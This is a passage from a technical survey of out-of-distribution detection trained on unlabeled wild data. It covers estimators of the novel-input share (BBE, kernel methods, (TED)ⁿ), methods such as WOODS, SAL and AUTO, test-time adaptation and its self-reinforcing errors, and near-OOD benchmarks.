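The wild acceptance identity turns any detector into a bound on π. Unknown inputs cannot contribute less than nothing to the accepted wild inputs, so

$$\pi \ge 1 - \frac{\text{wild acceptance rate}}{1-\text{false alarm rate}}$$

The detector above accepts 87.5% of the wild data at a 5% false alarm rate, so π is at least 1 − 0.875/0.95, or 7.9%. If the true π is 10%, this detector misses 20% of unknown inputs. A detector that misses 60% of them at the same false alarm rate accepts 91.5% of the wild data, which gives a lower bound of only 3.7%. Detectors that miss fewer unknown inputs give tighter bounds, and Blanchard and colleagues show that the best bound over all detectors equals π under irreducibility.

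With finite samples, they add a margin of error to the wild acceptance rate and subtract a margin from the ID acceptance rate. For one detector, fixed in advance and tested on 10,000 wild and 10,000 ID inputs, the margins are about 1.4 points and the lower bound drops from 7.9% to 5.1%, with at least 90% confidence. If the learner searches a set of detectors with a VC dimension of 10 using the same data, the margin in their consistency theorem is about 29 points, which makes the bound useless at this sample size. It is therefore better to train the detector on one part of the data and compute the bound on another.

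The lower bound also tests whether π = 0, in which case detectors trained on the wild pool learn only noise. If the bound is positive, the pool contains novelties, but no test can show that a pool contains none. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, when the input space is infinite, no useful upper confidence bound on π holds for every possible pair of distributions. An operator therefore cannot certify from unlabeled data alone that, say, at most 1% of incoming inputs are novel.

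The reason is that novelties can satisfy irreducibility and still be almost indistinguishable from known inputs. Suppose unknown inputs follow $P_{\text{in}}$ except that they never fall in a region with one millionth of the mass of $P_{\text{in}}$. In principle the data determine π, but a sample of 10,000 would rarely contain even one input from that region. Their estimator converges to π as the samples grow, but possibly very slowly, and for any fixed sample size every estimator has a worst-case average error above some fixed constant.

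### Rates of convergence

The general name for this problem is mixture proportion estimation. Guaranteeing how fast the estimate converges requires a stronger assumption. Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, assumes that some region contains at least a fixed share γ of the familiar inputs and no unknown ones. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, call this the anchor set condition. Under this condition, the error of the 2010 estimator shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smaller sample's size.

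That estimator is impractical to compute because it requires searching over families of sets. Ramaswamy and colleagues instead test each candidate value of π.

1. Subtract a share (1 − guess) of the familiar distribution from the wild one and divide by the guess. If the guess is right, what remains is $P_{\text{out}}$.
2. Measure how far the remainder lies from the nearest genuine probability distribution. The distance uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are.
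3. Lower the guess until this distance starts to rise steeply, and return that point.

In the example with the two intervals, a guess of 0.2 gives each interval a probability of 0.5, which is a valid distribution. A guess of 0.1 gives 0 and 1, which is also valid. A guess of 0.05 gives (0.90 − 0.95)/0.05 = −1 on the first interval and 2 on the second. These sum to 1, but a probability cannot be negative, so the guess is too low. Like its predecessor, the method finds $\pi_{\min}$. With samples, it relies on a threshold for what counts as steep.

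Ramaswamy and colleagues prove the same square-root rate under a version of the anchor condition adapted to kernels. At π = 0.1, with a generous margin between the groups and 80% confidence, their theorem requires about 690,000 inputs in the smaller sample, but their experiments used only 400 to 3,200 inputs in total. Even so, their method did as well as or better than the methods they compared it with on five of the six standard datasets.

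The published algorithm searches only guesses between 0.1 and 1 because the researchers saw little to gain from searching further. It therefore cannot return a share of novel inputs below 0.1, the default on the shared benchmark, unless the user widens the range.

### The unbiased risk formula and a wrong π

Learning from positive and unlabeled data, or PU learning, is the same problem under another name. Here the positives are the ID inputs, and the unlabeled sample is the wild data. Most of this literature aims for the lowest overall error, (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × miss rate, and so has to know π. Solving the wild acceptance identity for the miss rate gives

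$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{wild acceptance rate} - (1-\pi)(1-\text{false alarm rate})}{\pi}$$

Every quantity on the right except π is observable. Substituting this expression into the overall error gives a risk estimate that is correct on average and that a learner can compute without any labeled novel inputs. Replacing the counts with a smooth loss makes it possible to train a detector on this estimate.

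The next table shows what happens when the learner uses the wrong value of π. The true value is 0.1, and the detector is again the one that accepts 87.5% of the wild data at a 5% false alarm rate. The last column is the net weight of the false alarm rate in the overall error. The miss rate has a weight of 0.1 in every row.

| Assumed π | Computed miss rate | Weight on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
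| 0.05 | −55% | 1.00 |
| 0.08 | 1% | 0.94 |
| 0.1 (true) | 20% | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.10 |

The computed miss rate is extremely sensitive to the assumed π. A value of 0.08 makes a mediocre detector look nearly perfect, and 0.05, which is below the lower bound of 0.079, gives an impossible negative rate that reveals the error. Training is less sensitive. Overestimating π by 0.01 lowers the weight on false alarms by 0.02, so doubling π from 0.1 to 0.2 still leaves that weight seven times as large as the weight on misses. The weight on false alarms reaches zero at an assumed π of 0.55, and above that a detector that rejects everything has the lowest computed risk.

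The formula can fail with deep networks even when π is correct. A network that memorizes its training data can accept every labeled input and reject every wild one. At π = 0.1, the formula's term for errors on unknown inputs is then 0 − 0.9 × 1, or −0.9. A common remedy, known as nnPU, sets the term to zero when it is negative. Some recent work in this field still assumes a known π. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026), which trains a ranking for a chosen range of error rates, does so by default and uses an estimate when π is unknown.

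### Best bin estimation

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposes best bin estimation (BBE), which uses a neural network to estimate π.

1. Train a classifier to tell labeled ID inputs from wild ones, and set some of both aside.
2. Score the held-out inputs, with high scores for those that look familiar.
3. For each threshold $c$, compute the share of wild inputs that score above $c$ and divide it by the share of labeled inputs that do.
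4. Pick the threshold at which this ratio plus a margin of error is smallest. The ratio there is the estimate of 1 − π.

The mixture formula explains why this works. Write $q(c)$ for the share of a distribution that scores above $c$, the "top bin". Then

$$\frac{q_{\text{wild}}(c)}{q_{\text{in}}(c)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{q_{\text{out}}(c)}{q_{\text{in}}(c)}$$

and the last term vanishes if no unknown input reaches the bin. This is the 2010 lower bound in another form, with the thresholds of one trained score in place of an intractable family of detectors.

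The choice between a pure bin and a large one depends on the margin of error. Suppose there are 10,000 held-out labeled inputs, 10,000 held-out wild inputs, and π = 0.1. If the bin holds 40% of ID inputs and 2% of unknown ones, the ratio of the wild fraction to the labeled fraction is 0.362/0.4, so the estimate of π is 0.095, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. A bin with 1% of ID inputs and no unknown ones gives the right estimate on average, but it contains only about 100 labeled and 90 wild inputs, so the standard deviation is 0.13, which is larger than π itself.

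Garg and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at the square-root rate if some bin contains a fixed share of the ID inputs and no unknown ones. The classifier only has to rank a group of clearly familiar inputs at the top, and its probabilities need not be accurate. If the purest bin contains a small share of unknown inputs, the estimate of π is too low by a proportional amount, 5% in the example.

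When novelties are rare, sampling error matters more than this bias. At π = 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.016 is too large to distinguish the novel share from zero. A better classifier that put 90% of ID inputs in the clean bin would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.005, but that is still half of π. LoD needs the repair suggested above when novelties are rare, and in those cases the repair would require far more wild inputs.

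### Discarding the familiar part of the pool

Garg and colleagues' second method, conditional value ignoring risk (CVIR), uses the estimate to train the detector. In each epoch, it ranks the wild inputs by their loss when labeled as novel, drops the share 1 − π with the highest loss, and trains the network to separate the labeled inputs from the rest. The dropped inputs are the ones that look most familiar, and leaving them out avoids training the network to memorize them as novel. Because the ranking is redone each epoch, an input dropped early can return.

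With 10,000 wild inputs at π = 0.1, CVIR should keep 1,000. If the estimate is 0.15, it keeps 1,500, and at least a third of these are familiar even with a perfect ranking. If the estimate is 0.05, it keeps 500, which may all be novel, but it leaves out at least half of the novel inputs. Underestimating π is safer here, and irreducibility-based estimates err in that direction when irreducibility fails.

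The combined method, (TED)ⁿ, alternates between BBE and CVIR. It first trains the classifier for 100 epochs to separate labeled from wild inputs, because early in training the estimated familiar share is often close to 1 and CVIR would discard the whole pool. Each later epoch re-estimates π with BBE on held-out data and then trains with CVIR. A cleaner pool makes the classifier's top bin purer, which improves the next estimate.

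The experiments split standard datasets into two groups of classes, for example the first five classes of CIFAR-10 and the other five, and treat one group as unknown. In the main results, the share of novel inputs is one half. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated share. The kernel method comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues and is applied to images reduced to 50 dimensions. DEDPUL, an earlier method, also starts from a classifier.

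| Task | Network | (TED)ⁿ | BBE alone | DEDPUL | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against five | ResNet-18 | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10, dogs against cats | ResNet-18 | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.331 |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 against 5–9 | Multilayer perceptron | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| IMDb film reviews | BERT | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.016 | – |

For BBE and DEDPUL, the researchers used labeled examples of both groups to choose the best point to stop training. (TED)ⁿ did not need this. On CIFAR-10 it also classified more accurately than nnPU (82.7% against 77.2%), even though nnPU was given the true share. CVIR with the true share reached 82.3%, so estimating the share did not reduce accuracy there.

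The gains depend on the network. With a multilayer perceptron, a simple network poorly suited to photographs, (TED)ⁿ had an error of 0.225 on CIFAR-10, worse than BBE alone at 0.177 and DEDPUL at 0.138. Even the good results would be too imprecise when novel inputs are rare. An error of 0.026 is small next to a novel share of 0.5 but about a quarter of a share of 0.1. For dogs and cats, the pair in the table that looks most alike, the error is 0.078, so a deployer at π = 0.1 would learn very little about the novel share.

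*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses BBE to estimate the share of positives, though the paper's method works with any estimator.

### When the known classes change proportions too

All of these estimators assume that familiar wild inputs follow $P_{\text{in}}$, including its mix of classes. Suppose the labeled data are half cats and half dogs, while the wild data are 80% dogs, 10% cats and 10% foxes. In a bin of unmistakable cats, the ratio of the wild share to the labeled share would be 0.2, so BBE would estimate that 80% of the wild inputs are novel instead of 10%. CVIR would then train the detector to reject most of the dogs.

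*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) defines a problem in which class proportions may change arbitrarily between training and deployment and one new class may appear, but the distribution of inputs within each known class stays the same. The learner has to estimate all the proportions, including that of the new class, and then build a classifier for the deployment data. PU learning is the special case with one known class, and ordinary label shift, in which only the proportions change, is the case without a new class.

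The mixture formula suggests estimating each known class's share separately. The lowest ratio is 0.8 when the wild data are compared with the labeled dogs alone and 0.1 when they are compared with the cats, which leaves 0.1 for the foxes. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, had already estimated class proportions when one class has no labeled examples. Each known class now needs its own anchor, a kind of input that neither the other classes nor the novelties produce.

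Small errors in the estimated class shares add up when there are many classes. Suppose that for each of a hundred classes, the best bin holds 40% of that class's images and 0.1% of all others. Each class's share is then overestimated by about 0.0025, or 0.25 in total. If the true share of novel inputs π is 0.1, its estimate would be negative. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) discusses the upward bias of such class-share estimates and a correction that penalizes impossible mixtures. Its method starts with a separate detector for each known class.

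Garg and colleagues (2022) build their methods on the outputs of ordinary classifiers and report accuracy gains of 10–25% on the new mixture over earlier domain adaptation methods, across image, text and medical data. They prove that the estimated proportions converge to the true ones, but their guarantee for the classifier holds only for linear models on Gaussian data. Their tests were semi-synthetic and kept the distribution of inputs within each class fixed, as the methods assume. Blurred or noisy wild images would violate this assumption, and they also break WOODS.

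### Estimators that use extra information

When irreducibility fails, more data of the same kind cannot help, so later estimators use additional assumptions or information. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) points out that in this case the usual methods overstate the familiar share however large the samples are. It gives a condition weaker than irreducibility and a procedure that resamples the data before running any existing estimator.

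The two-interval example shows how this kind of correction can succeed. When π is 0.2, eight of every nine wild inputs on the first interval are familiar. This can't be determined from the wild data alone, but suppose a developer learns it by labeling a few of those inputs by hand. Randomly discarding one in nine wild inputs on that interval leaves 90% of the whole pool. An ordinary estimator puts the familiar share of the thinned pool at 0.8/0.9, and multiplying by 0.9 gives the correct familiar share of the original pool, 0.8.

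Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, estimate the share in a new unlabeled sample when it may differ from the share in an older one. Their kernel estimator has an explicit solution and a computable error bound. By the mixture formula, the difference between wild and familiar data is π times the difference between unknown and familiar data. If the unknown kinds have stayed the same and the new sample lies 1.5 times as far from the familiar data as the old one, its π is 1.5 times as large. This comparison doesn't need irreducibility, but it gives the new share only if the old one is known.

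*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) assumes that two parts of an input are independent within a group. The mixture proportion then solves a quadratic equation whose coefficients the learner can estimate, and the estimate converges to the true value. For example, suppose π is 0.2 and each input has two yes-or-no features that are independent within both groups. Each feature is present in half of the familiar inputs and 80% of the unknown ones. In the wild data, each feature is then present 56% of the time, 0.06 more than in the familiar data, and the two features have a covariance of 0.0144. Dividing that covariance by 0.06² gives 4, which is (1 − π)/π, so π is 0.2. An estimator that relies on irreducibility would converge to 0.168, because too many unknown inputs have neither feature.

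This estimate assumes that the two parts of an image are independent within the unknown group, which may not hold for the wild data. If the unknown group mixes house numbers with textures, one part of an image is a good predictor of the other, and the equation would count that dependence as an effect of π.

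## When the novel inputs or their share change after collection

The estimators in the last section describe the wild pool at the time of collection. A detector trained on that pool may run for months afterwards, while unknown inputs become rarer or more common, or a new kind appears. A change in their share doesn't change the detector's error rates, but if they become rarer, most of its alarms can be false. A new kind of unknown input can raise the miss rate, which rose from under 1% to over 70% in one WOODS experiment.

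### A changed share

Each error rate covers only familiar or only unknown inputs, so neither moves when the balance between the two changes. The share of rejections that are really unknown does move. For a detector that catches a share $d$ of unknown inputs at a false alarm rate $f$, it is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table shows 10,000 inputs at five values of π, for a detector with 90% detection and 5% false alarms.

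| π | Unknown inputs rejected | Familiar inputs rejected | Share of rejections that are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 0.01 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

If π falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the share of rejected inputs that are truly novel drops from two in three to about one in seven, even though the detector is the same. Restoring two in three would require a false alarm rate of 0.45% with detection still at 90%. Detection would probably drop at so strict a threshold, and FPR95 doesn't show by how much, because it fixes false alarms at 5%. SAL could do badly here because its filter wrongly picks some familiar images.

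The ranking of inputs does not depend on π, so a detector whose threshold is set to limit false alarms needs no retraining when only the share changes. A detector that minimizes overall error needs a correction. Suppose an input has a 90% probability of being novel at π = 0.1, or odds of 9 to 1. When π falls to 0.01, the odds shrink by a factor of 11 and the probability becomes 45%, so a rule that rejects anything above 50% should now accept this input. The correction takes one multiplication but requires the new share, which Mielniczuk and colleagues' estimator could supply if the old share is known.

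Katz-Samuels, Du, Geng and their colleagues each train a new detector at every value of π, so their published sweeps measure how few unknown inputs a method can learn from. The sweeps don't test how a trained detector performs when the novel inputs or their share change later. Running one trained detector on streams with different shares of unknown inputs would give the same FPR95 and AUROC, apart from noise, because neither metric depends on the ratio of known to unknown inputs. A useful test would fix the threshold in advance and report the share of rejected inputs that are unknown.

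An operator can track the total rejection rate without labels, but a drop in it has more than one possible cause. In the table, the detector rejects 13.5% of inputs at π = 0.1 and 5.85% at π = 0.01. If the rate falls from 13.5% to 5.85%, unknown inputs may have become a tenth as common. Or they may be as common as before but of a new kind, of which the detector misses 86.5%.

### New kinds of unknown input

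The unmatched tests on the shared benchmark approximate a new kind of input appearing after collection. The unknown images in the wild pool come from 300K Random Images, and the test uses the five other collections. The table gives the FPR95 percentages that Katz-Samuels and colleagues report for CIFAR-100. The energy score uses no wild data, and the last column is for a pool with no familiar images.

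| Unknown images | Energy score | WOODS, matched, π = 0.1 | WOODS, unmatched, π = 0.1 | WOODS, unmatched, π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.82 | 0.52 | 71.67 | 62.13 |
| LSUN-Resize | 79.47 | 0.38 | 59.27 | 45.87 |
| LSUN-Crop | 35.32 | 0.93 | 15.03 | 13.48 |
| Textures | 79.41 | 17.92 | 61.38 | 56.83 |
| Places365 | 80.56 | 37.90 | 64.19 | 54.57 |
| Average | 72.12 | 11.53 | 54.31 | 46.58 |

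WOODS misses 0.52% of house numbers when its unlabeled pool contains house numbers and 71.67% when it doesn't. When the novel images in the pool and the test come from different collections, WOODS still beats the energy score on all five collections, but it keeps only about 30% of its average gain on matched tests. Removing every familiar image from the pool lowers the average miss rate on these unmatched tests by less than 8 points, so their presence is not the main problem.

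Some of the gap between 0.52% and 71.67% in the two WOODS columns at π = 0.1 comes from how narrow the house-number collection is, not just from the match. Even on held-out images from the scrape itself, WOODS misses 55.51%, about the same as its average on the five unmatched collections.

*AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing a change during deployment. Its CIFAR-100 classifier receives LSUN-Resize images first and Places365 images afterwards. WOODS missed 24.34% of the LSUN-Resize images and 75.87% of the Places365 images. On Places365, a baseline using only the classifier's confidence missed 80.81%, and OE, trained on TinyImageNet without deployment data, missed 63.36%. After the change, training on varied outliers from elsewhere worked better than training on deployment data from before it. The WOODS results look weak, though, since Katz-Samuels and colleagues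 report that it missed 0.38% of LSUN-Resize images with a different network.

Du and colleagues ran the five-collection test for SAL on CIFAR-10, which is easier. The pool again contains 300K Random Images at π = 0.1. FPR95 and AUROC are in percent.

| Unknown images | SAL, matched FPR95 | SAL, unmatched FPR95 | WOODS, unmatched FPR95 | SAL, unmatched AUROC | WOODS, unmatched AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
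| SVHN | 0.02 | 4.94 | 5.70 | 97.53 | 98.54 |
| LSUN-Resize | 0.01 | 3.46 | 4.13 | 98.15 | 99.01 |
| LSUN-Crop | 0.07 | 2.73 | 1.31 | 98.23 | 99.66 |
| Textures | 0.90 | 11.60 | 17.92 | 97.21 | 96.43 |
| Places365 | 2.57 | 14.76 | 19.14 | 96.25 | 95.74 |
| Average | 0.71 | 7.50 | 9.64 | 97.47 | 97.88 |

Miss rates are much lower than on CIFAR-100, and SAL and WOODS both clearly beat the energy score, which misses 32.87% of novel inputs on average. But SAL's average miss rate is ten times what it was in the matched setting, while that of WOODS rises from 3.77% to 9.64%. The average miss rate of WOODS is now 1.3 times SAL's, down from five times. SAL also has a lower AUROC than WOODS on SVHN and both LSUN collections. It still has the lower FPR95 on SVHN and LSUN-Resize, so WOODS must detect more novel inputs there at some other false alarm rates.

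A likely reason is that SAL's detector, like that of WOODS-alt, learns about unknown inputs only from the pool and does not start from the energy score.

Even a change in image processing can affect detection. In the earlier CIFAR-100 test, with cropped TinyImageNet photographs in the pool and resized ones in the test, SAL missed 43.11% of the novel images. With the two versions swapped, it missed 19.30%. Two earlier methods, STEP and TSL, did worse in both directions. The detector has evidently learned something about how the images were prepared as well as what they show.

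### Why the theorems don't apply

The guarantees for WOODS (Proposition 3.1) and SAL (Theorem 3) cover only unknown inputs drawn from $P_{\text{out}}$, the distribution that supplied the pool's unknown inputs. Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe their energy-based approach as having an advantage over the 2010 work because it also considers a different distribution at test time. Only experiments support this, because their proposition does not include the test distribution.

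The best detector for the mixture rejects inputs that are more typical of $P_{\text{out}}$ than of $P_{\text{in}}$, so it can miss kinds of novel input that first appear after collection. In the earlier sensor example, the detector trained on stuck sensors rejects readings within 0.063 of zero. Suppose a new fault gives readings around 5, with a standard deviation of 1. Normal sensors almost never produce such readings, yet this detector accepts practically all of them, and rejecting a random 5% of inputs would work better. A density detector, which was nearly useless for stuck sensors, rejects readings more than 1.96 from zero and catches 99.9% of the new faults.

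A detector's miss rate on a new distribution can exceed its miss rate on the old one by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. For house numbers and textures this distance is close to 1, so the old miss rate puts almost no limit on the new one. If a fifth of the unknown inputs are of new kinds and the detector misses 5% of the old kinds, it misses at most 24% of all unknown inputs (0.8 × 5% + 20%). A guarantee for new kinds needs some assumption about how they relate to the old ones or to the familiar data.

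### AUTO: updating the network on the live stream

A detector can continue learning during deployment if the unknown inputs keep changing. AUTO (Adaptive Outlier Optimization) starts from an ordinary trained classifier and updates it on inputs that arrive one at a time.

1. Before deployment, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the classifier's confidence on the labeled images. Set an upper threshold at $\mu + k_1\sigma$ and a lower one at $\mu - k_2\sigma$.
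2. For each new input, compute the confidence of the network in its current state.
3. If the confidence is above the upper threshold, treat the input as familiar and store it in a memory bank, which holds one image per class. The network doesn't change.
4. If the confidence is below the lower threshold, treat the input as unknown and take two gradient steps. The loss adds the OE term on this input, the classification loss on the memory bank and, with a weight of 0.1, a penalty if the predicted class differs from that of a frozen copy of the original network.
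5. After each such input, lower the lower threshold by averaging the input's confidence into it.

Only the last block of layers changes. Updating this block took 3.4 times as long as running the network unchanged. Updating the whole network increased that to 11.2 times and gave a worse detector.

The starting thresholds are computed from images that the network has already fitted. For CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-34, μ is 0.9977 and σ is 0.0111. (The published formula for σ omits the square and would always give zero.) If $k_2 = 3$, the lower threshold would be 0.964, and many new photographs of known classes surely fall below that, since the network mislabels 22% of them. Yang and colleagues report that the filter can misclassify familiar images as unknown at the start, which is why they added the penalty. Any $k_1$ above 0.21 would put the upper threshold above 1, and no input could then enter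 the memory bank.

The lower threshold can only fall. This makes sense while the updates reduce the network's confidence on all inputs, but if a new kind of unknown input appears later and the network is moderately confident on it, that confidence could stay above the threshold and the input would trigger no learning.

On CIFAR-100 with half of the stream unknown, AUTO's average FPR95 over six collections is 11.85% with a ResNet-34, compared with 34.90% for WOODS and 58.52% for OE. With a Wide ResNet the gap between AUTO and WOODS is smaller, at 17.55% against 22.65%. On CIFAR-10 with the Wide ResNet, AUTO reaches 9.45%, but the energy version of OE with clean outliers reaches 2.91%. On ImageNet-1k, AUTO's average FPR95 is 13.47%, compared with 28.57% for the best non-adaptive method in the comparison, but classification accuracy falls from 76.12% to 73.38%.

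When the unknown images changed from LSUN-Resize to Places365, the share that AUTO missed rose from 0.74% to 51.75%, which was still 24 points lower than WOODS after the change. Yang and colleagues write that starting with LSUN-Resize helped, but the benefit was only 0.6 points, since a network that started with Places365 missed 52.35%.

AUTO learns from the stream, so its miss rate depends on π, unlike a finished detector's. The table gives FPR95 in percent for CIFAR-100.

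| Share of the stream that is unknown | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.55 | 81.50 |
| 0.1 | 44.86 | 77.80 |
| 0.3 | 23.05 | 52.87 |
| 0.5 | 19.11 | 47.54 |
| 0.7 | 16.49 | 46.34 |
| 0.9 | 23.50 | 42.12 |

AUTO's main CIFAR results use an unknown-input share of π = 0.5. At π = 0.1, the default elsewhere on the benchmark, the updates improve the result on Places365 by less than 4 points. One cause is that there are fewer unknown images to learn from. Another may be that a larger share of the images the filter selects as unknown are actually familiar. Suppose the filter selects 80% of unknown inputs and 10% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it would select 4,000 unknown and 500 familiar at π = 0.5, but 800 unknown and 900 familiar at π = 0.1. More than half of the updates at π = 0.1 would then make the network less confident on images it should recognize.

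At the other extreme, detection of Textures images gets worse when nine in ten inputs are unknown. Yang and colleagues attribute such reversals to unknown images that the method stores in its memory bank as familiar.

### Learning from its own mistakes

When AUTO's network trained without safeguards, using only the inputs it had marked as unknown, its classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 77.51% to 65.92%, and FPR95 was 60.26%. Adding the memory bank, which held 100 images, some of them collected without labels, brought accuracy back to 77.55% and FPR95 down to 12.54%. The penalty for changed predictions lowered FPR95 by only another 0.7 points.

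FPR95 also doesn't reflect a problem in live use. Yang and colleagues note that as the network learns from outliers, its confidence falls on all inputs. A researcher can set the 95% threshold after the stream has ended, but an operator has to set it beforehand, and a threshold chosen on the first day would reject more and more familiar inputs.

Later detectors store examples from the stream instead of updating the network. AdaODD (2023) adds the most familiar-looking inputs to a bank of known examples. OODD (2025) adds the most novel-looking ones to a dictionary of outliers and gives a higher novelty score to inputs that resemble those outliers. The preprint *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) analyzes how such a store can fill with errors.

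When unknown inputs arrive in bursts, with long stretches of only familiar inputs between them, a method that adds a fixed fraction of each batch to the dictionary will wrongly add familiar inputs during those stretches. Similar familiar inputs then look more novel, so the method is more likely to add them too.

Let ρ be the share of the dictionary that is familiar. Balachandran models the probability that the next addition is also familiar as $a + b\rho$, where $a$ is the error rate of a clean dictionary and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. The dictionary settles where the two are equal, at

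$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

as long as $b$ is below 1. With $a = 0.05$, the familiar share settles at 10% for $b = 0.5$ and at 50% for $b = 0.9$, and it reaches 100% for $b = 0.95$. The slope that Balachandran measured was about 0.95, which multiplies the initial error by 20. The preprint attributes this to the fixed fraction, so it is a property of the method's design more than of the data.

The experiments cover 96 settings with image, text and document data. In bursty streams with π of at most 0.1, more than 90% of the outlier dictionary was familiar, and the detector's AUROC was on average 16.3 points lower than without adaptation. In a repeat with new random seeds, the loss was 11.4 points. At π = 0.01, adaptation made detection worse in all 96 settings. Detectors that use banks of familiar examples, as AdaODD does, lost less than 3 points. AUTO's main tests use streams in which half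 of the inputs are unknown, which is far from the conditions that cause the collapse.

Balachandran's remedy is to judge each candidate against a fixed reserve of familiar data and never against the dictionary. The method computes a score that averages at most 1 for familiar inputs and admits only inputs that score at least 10. A familiar input can therefore be admitted at most a tenth of the time, and earlier errors don't make later ones more likely. The familiar share of the dictionary never exceeded 11.1% in the main experiments. However, the safe dictionary doesn't improve detection. The detector ranks inputs by its original score, and the preprint reports that using even a clean outlier dictionary made the ranking worse.

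This doesn't refute AUTO's gains, which come from changing the network rather than adding a store to a fixed one. But AUTO contains the same loop, because the updated network selects the inputs that will update it next. AUTO could break the loop by filtering with the frozen copy of the original network that it already keeps, but the filter would then stay as weak as the original classifier's confidence. Yang and colleagues don't test this change.

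Balachandran also proves a limit on any detector that adapts without labels. In one stream, every input is familiar, but unusual ones have become more common. In another, the familiar inputs are unchanged, and 5% of the stream is novelties that look exactly like the most unusual tenth of familiar inputs. Both streams have 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5%, of their inputs in this unusual region, and no test can tell them apart. A detector that limits false alarms to 10% on the first stream can reject only 10 of those 14.5 percentage points, so it catches at most 69% of the novelties in the second. When novelties make up 10% of the stream (π = 0.1), the limit is 53%. The limit applies only to novelties that could pass for unusual examples of known classes, so it would not apply to a house number among animals.

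Changes in how the known classes look are common enough to matter. A threshold that Balachandran set on training data for a false alarm rate of 10% gave a rate of 19.4% on test data.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, call adaptation only a temporary solution, because the model may eventually degrade until it has to be taken offline and retrained. They propose statistical tests that track an adapting model's performance without test labels and raise an alert when performance breaks a preset limit.

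Retraining on a fresh pool avoids the feedback loop. SAL, for example, computes its filter from a classifier trained only on labeled data, so wrong candidates in one round can't influence the next. But collecting a fresh pool takes time, and the old detector has to handle the new kind of input in the meantime. Collecting as many unknown images as the benchmark's pool has, about 2,800, takes some 28,000 inputs at π = 0.1 and 280,000 at π = 0.01.

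## Novelties that closely resemble the known classes

A fresh pool helps only if a method can pick out the unknown inputs in it, which gets harder the more they resemble the known classes. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, SAL misses an average of 0.71% of the unknown images on the shared benchmark, which are house numbers, textures and scenes. It misses 24.51% when the unknown images are the animals, plants and objects of CIFAR-100. Researchers call inputs like the house numbers far-OOD and inputs like the CIFAR-100 images near-OOD.

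### Why resemblance hurts

Some of the difficulty comes from overlap between familiar and unknown inputs. Suppose a detector uses a single measurement that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of input. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best detector misses 1% of the unknown inputs if the two means are four standard deviations apart, 36% if they are two apart and 74% if they are one apart. Because these are the lowest miss rates possible with that measurement, training on clean outliers would not reduce them.

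Learning is even harder when the wild data is a mixture, because the learner can measure the difference only through the wild acceptance rate. At π = 0.1 and a separation of four standard deviations, the best detector accepts 9.4 percentage points less of the wild data than one that rejects a random 5%. At one standard deviation the gap is only 2.1 points, and measuring it equally well takes more than ten times as many wild inputs.

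Photographs of different classes rarely overlap like this, since a person can almost always tell a wolf from a dog. The problem there is mostly in the network's features. A classifier trained to tell dogs from nine other classes need not represent what separates dogs from wolves, so it may confidently label a wolf as a dog, and SAL's filter tends to miss inputs that the classifier labels with confidence. SAL's theory is also weak for novelties close to the known classes. At π = 0.1, textures only just meet its condition on the gap between gradients, and any novelty whose average gradient was less than about three quarters as far from the familiar average as that of textures would fail it.

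### SAL and WOODS on near novelties

Du and colleagues ran two near-OOD tests. In one, the known classes come from CIFAR-10, the unknown part of the pool (π = 0.1) comes from the CIFAR-100 training images, and the test outliers are the CIFAR-100 test images. In the other, the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 are known and the last 50 are unknown. Both tests are matched. All figures are in percent.

| Known and unknown classes | SAL, FPR95 | WOODS, FPR95 | SAL, AUROC | WOODS, AUROC |
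|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 24.51 | 38.92 | 95.55 | 93.27 |
| Two halves of CIFAR-100 | 29.71 | 41.28 | 93.13 | 89.74 |

SAL still outperforms WOODS here, but by a smaller margin. On the standard CIFAR-10 tests, SAL misses about a fifth as many unknown images as WOODS, but here it misses 63% and 72% as many. At the rates in the first row, a stream of 10,000 inputs with 1,000 novelties would lead SAL to miss 245 of the novelties and reject 450 of the 9,000 familiar inputs.

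Du and colleagues don't report the filtering errors for these tests or the variation between runs, so their tables don't show whether the filter or the detector causes the poor results. The class-split tests in *LoD* suggest that the filter does. LoD trains the same detector on candidates chosen in a different way, and it missed far fewer unknown images when all the classes came from CIFAR-10.

### ERD: an ensemble that disagrees about novelties

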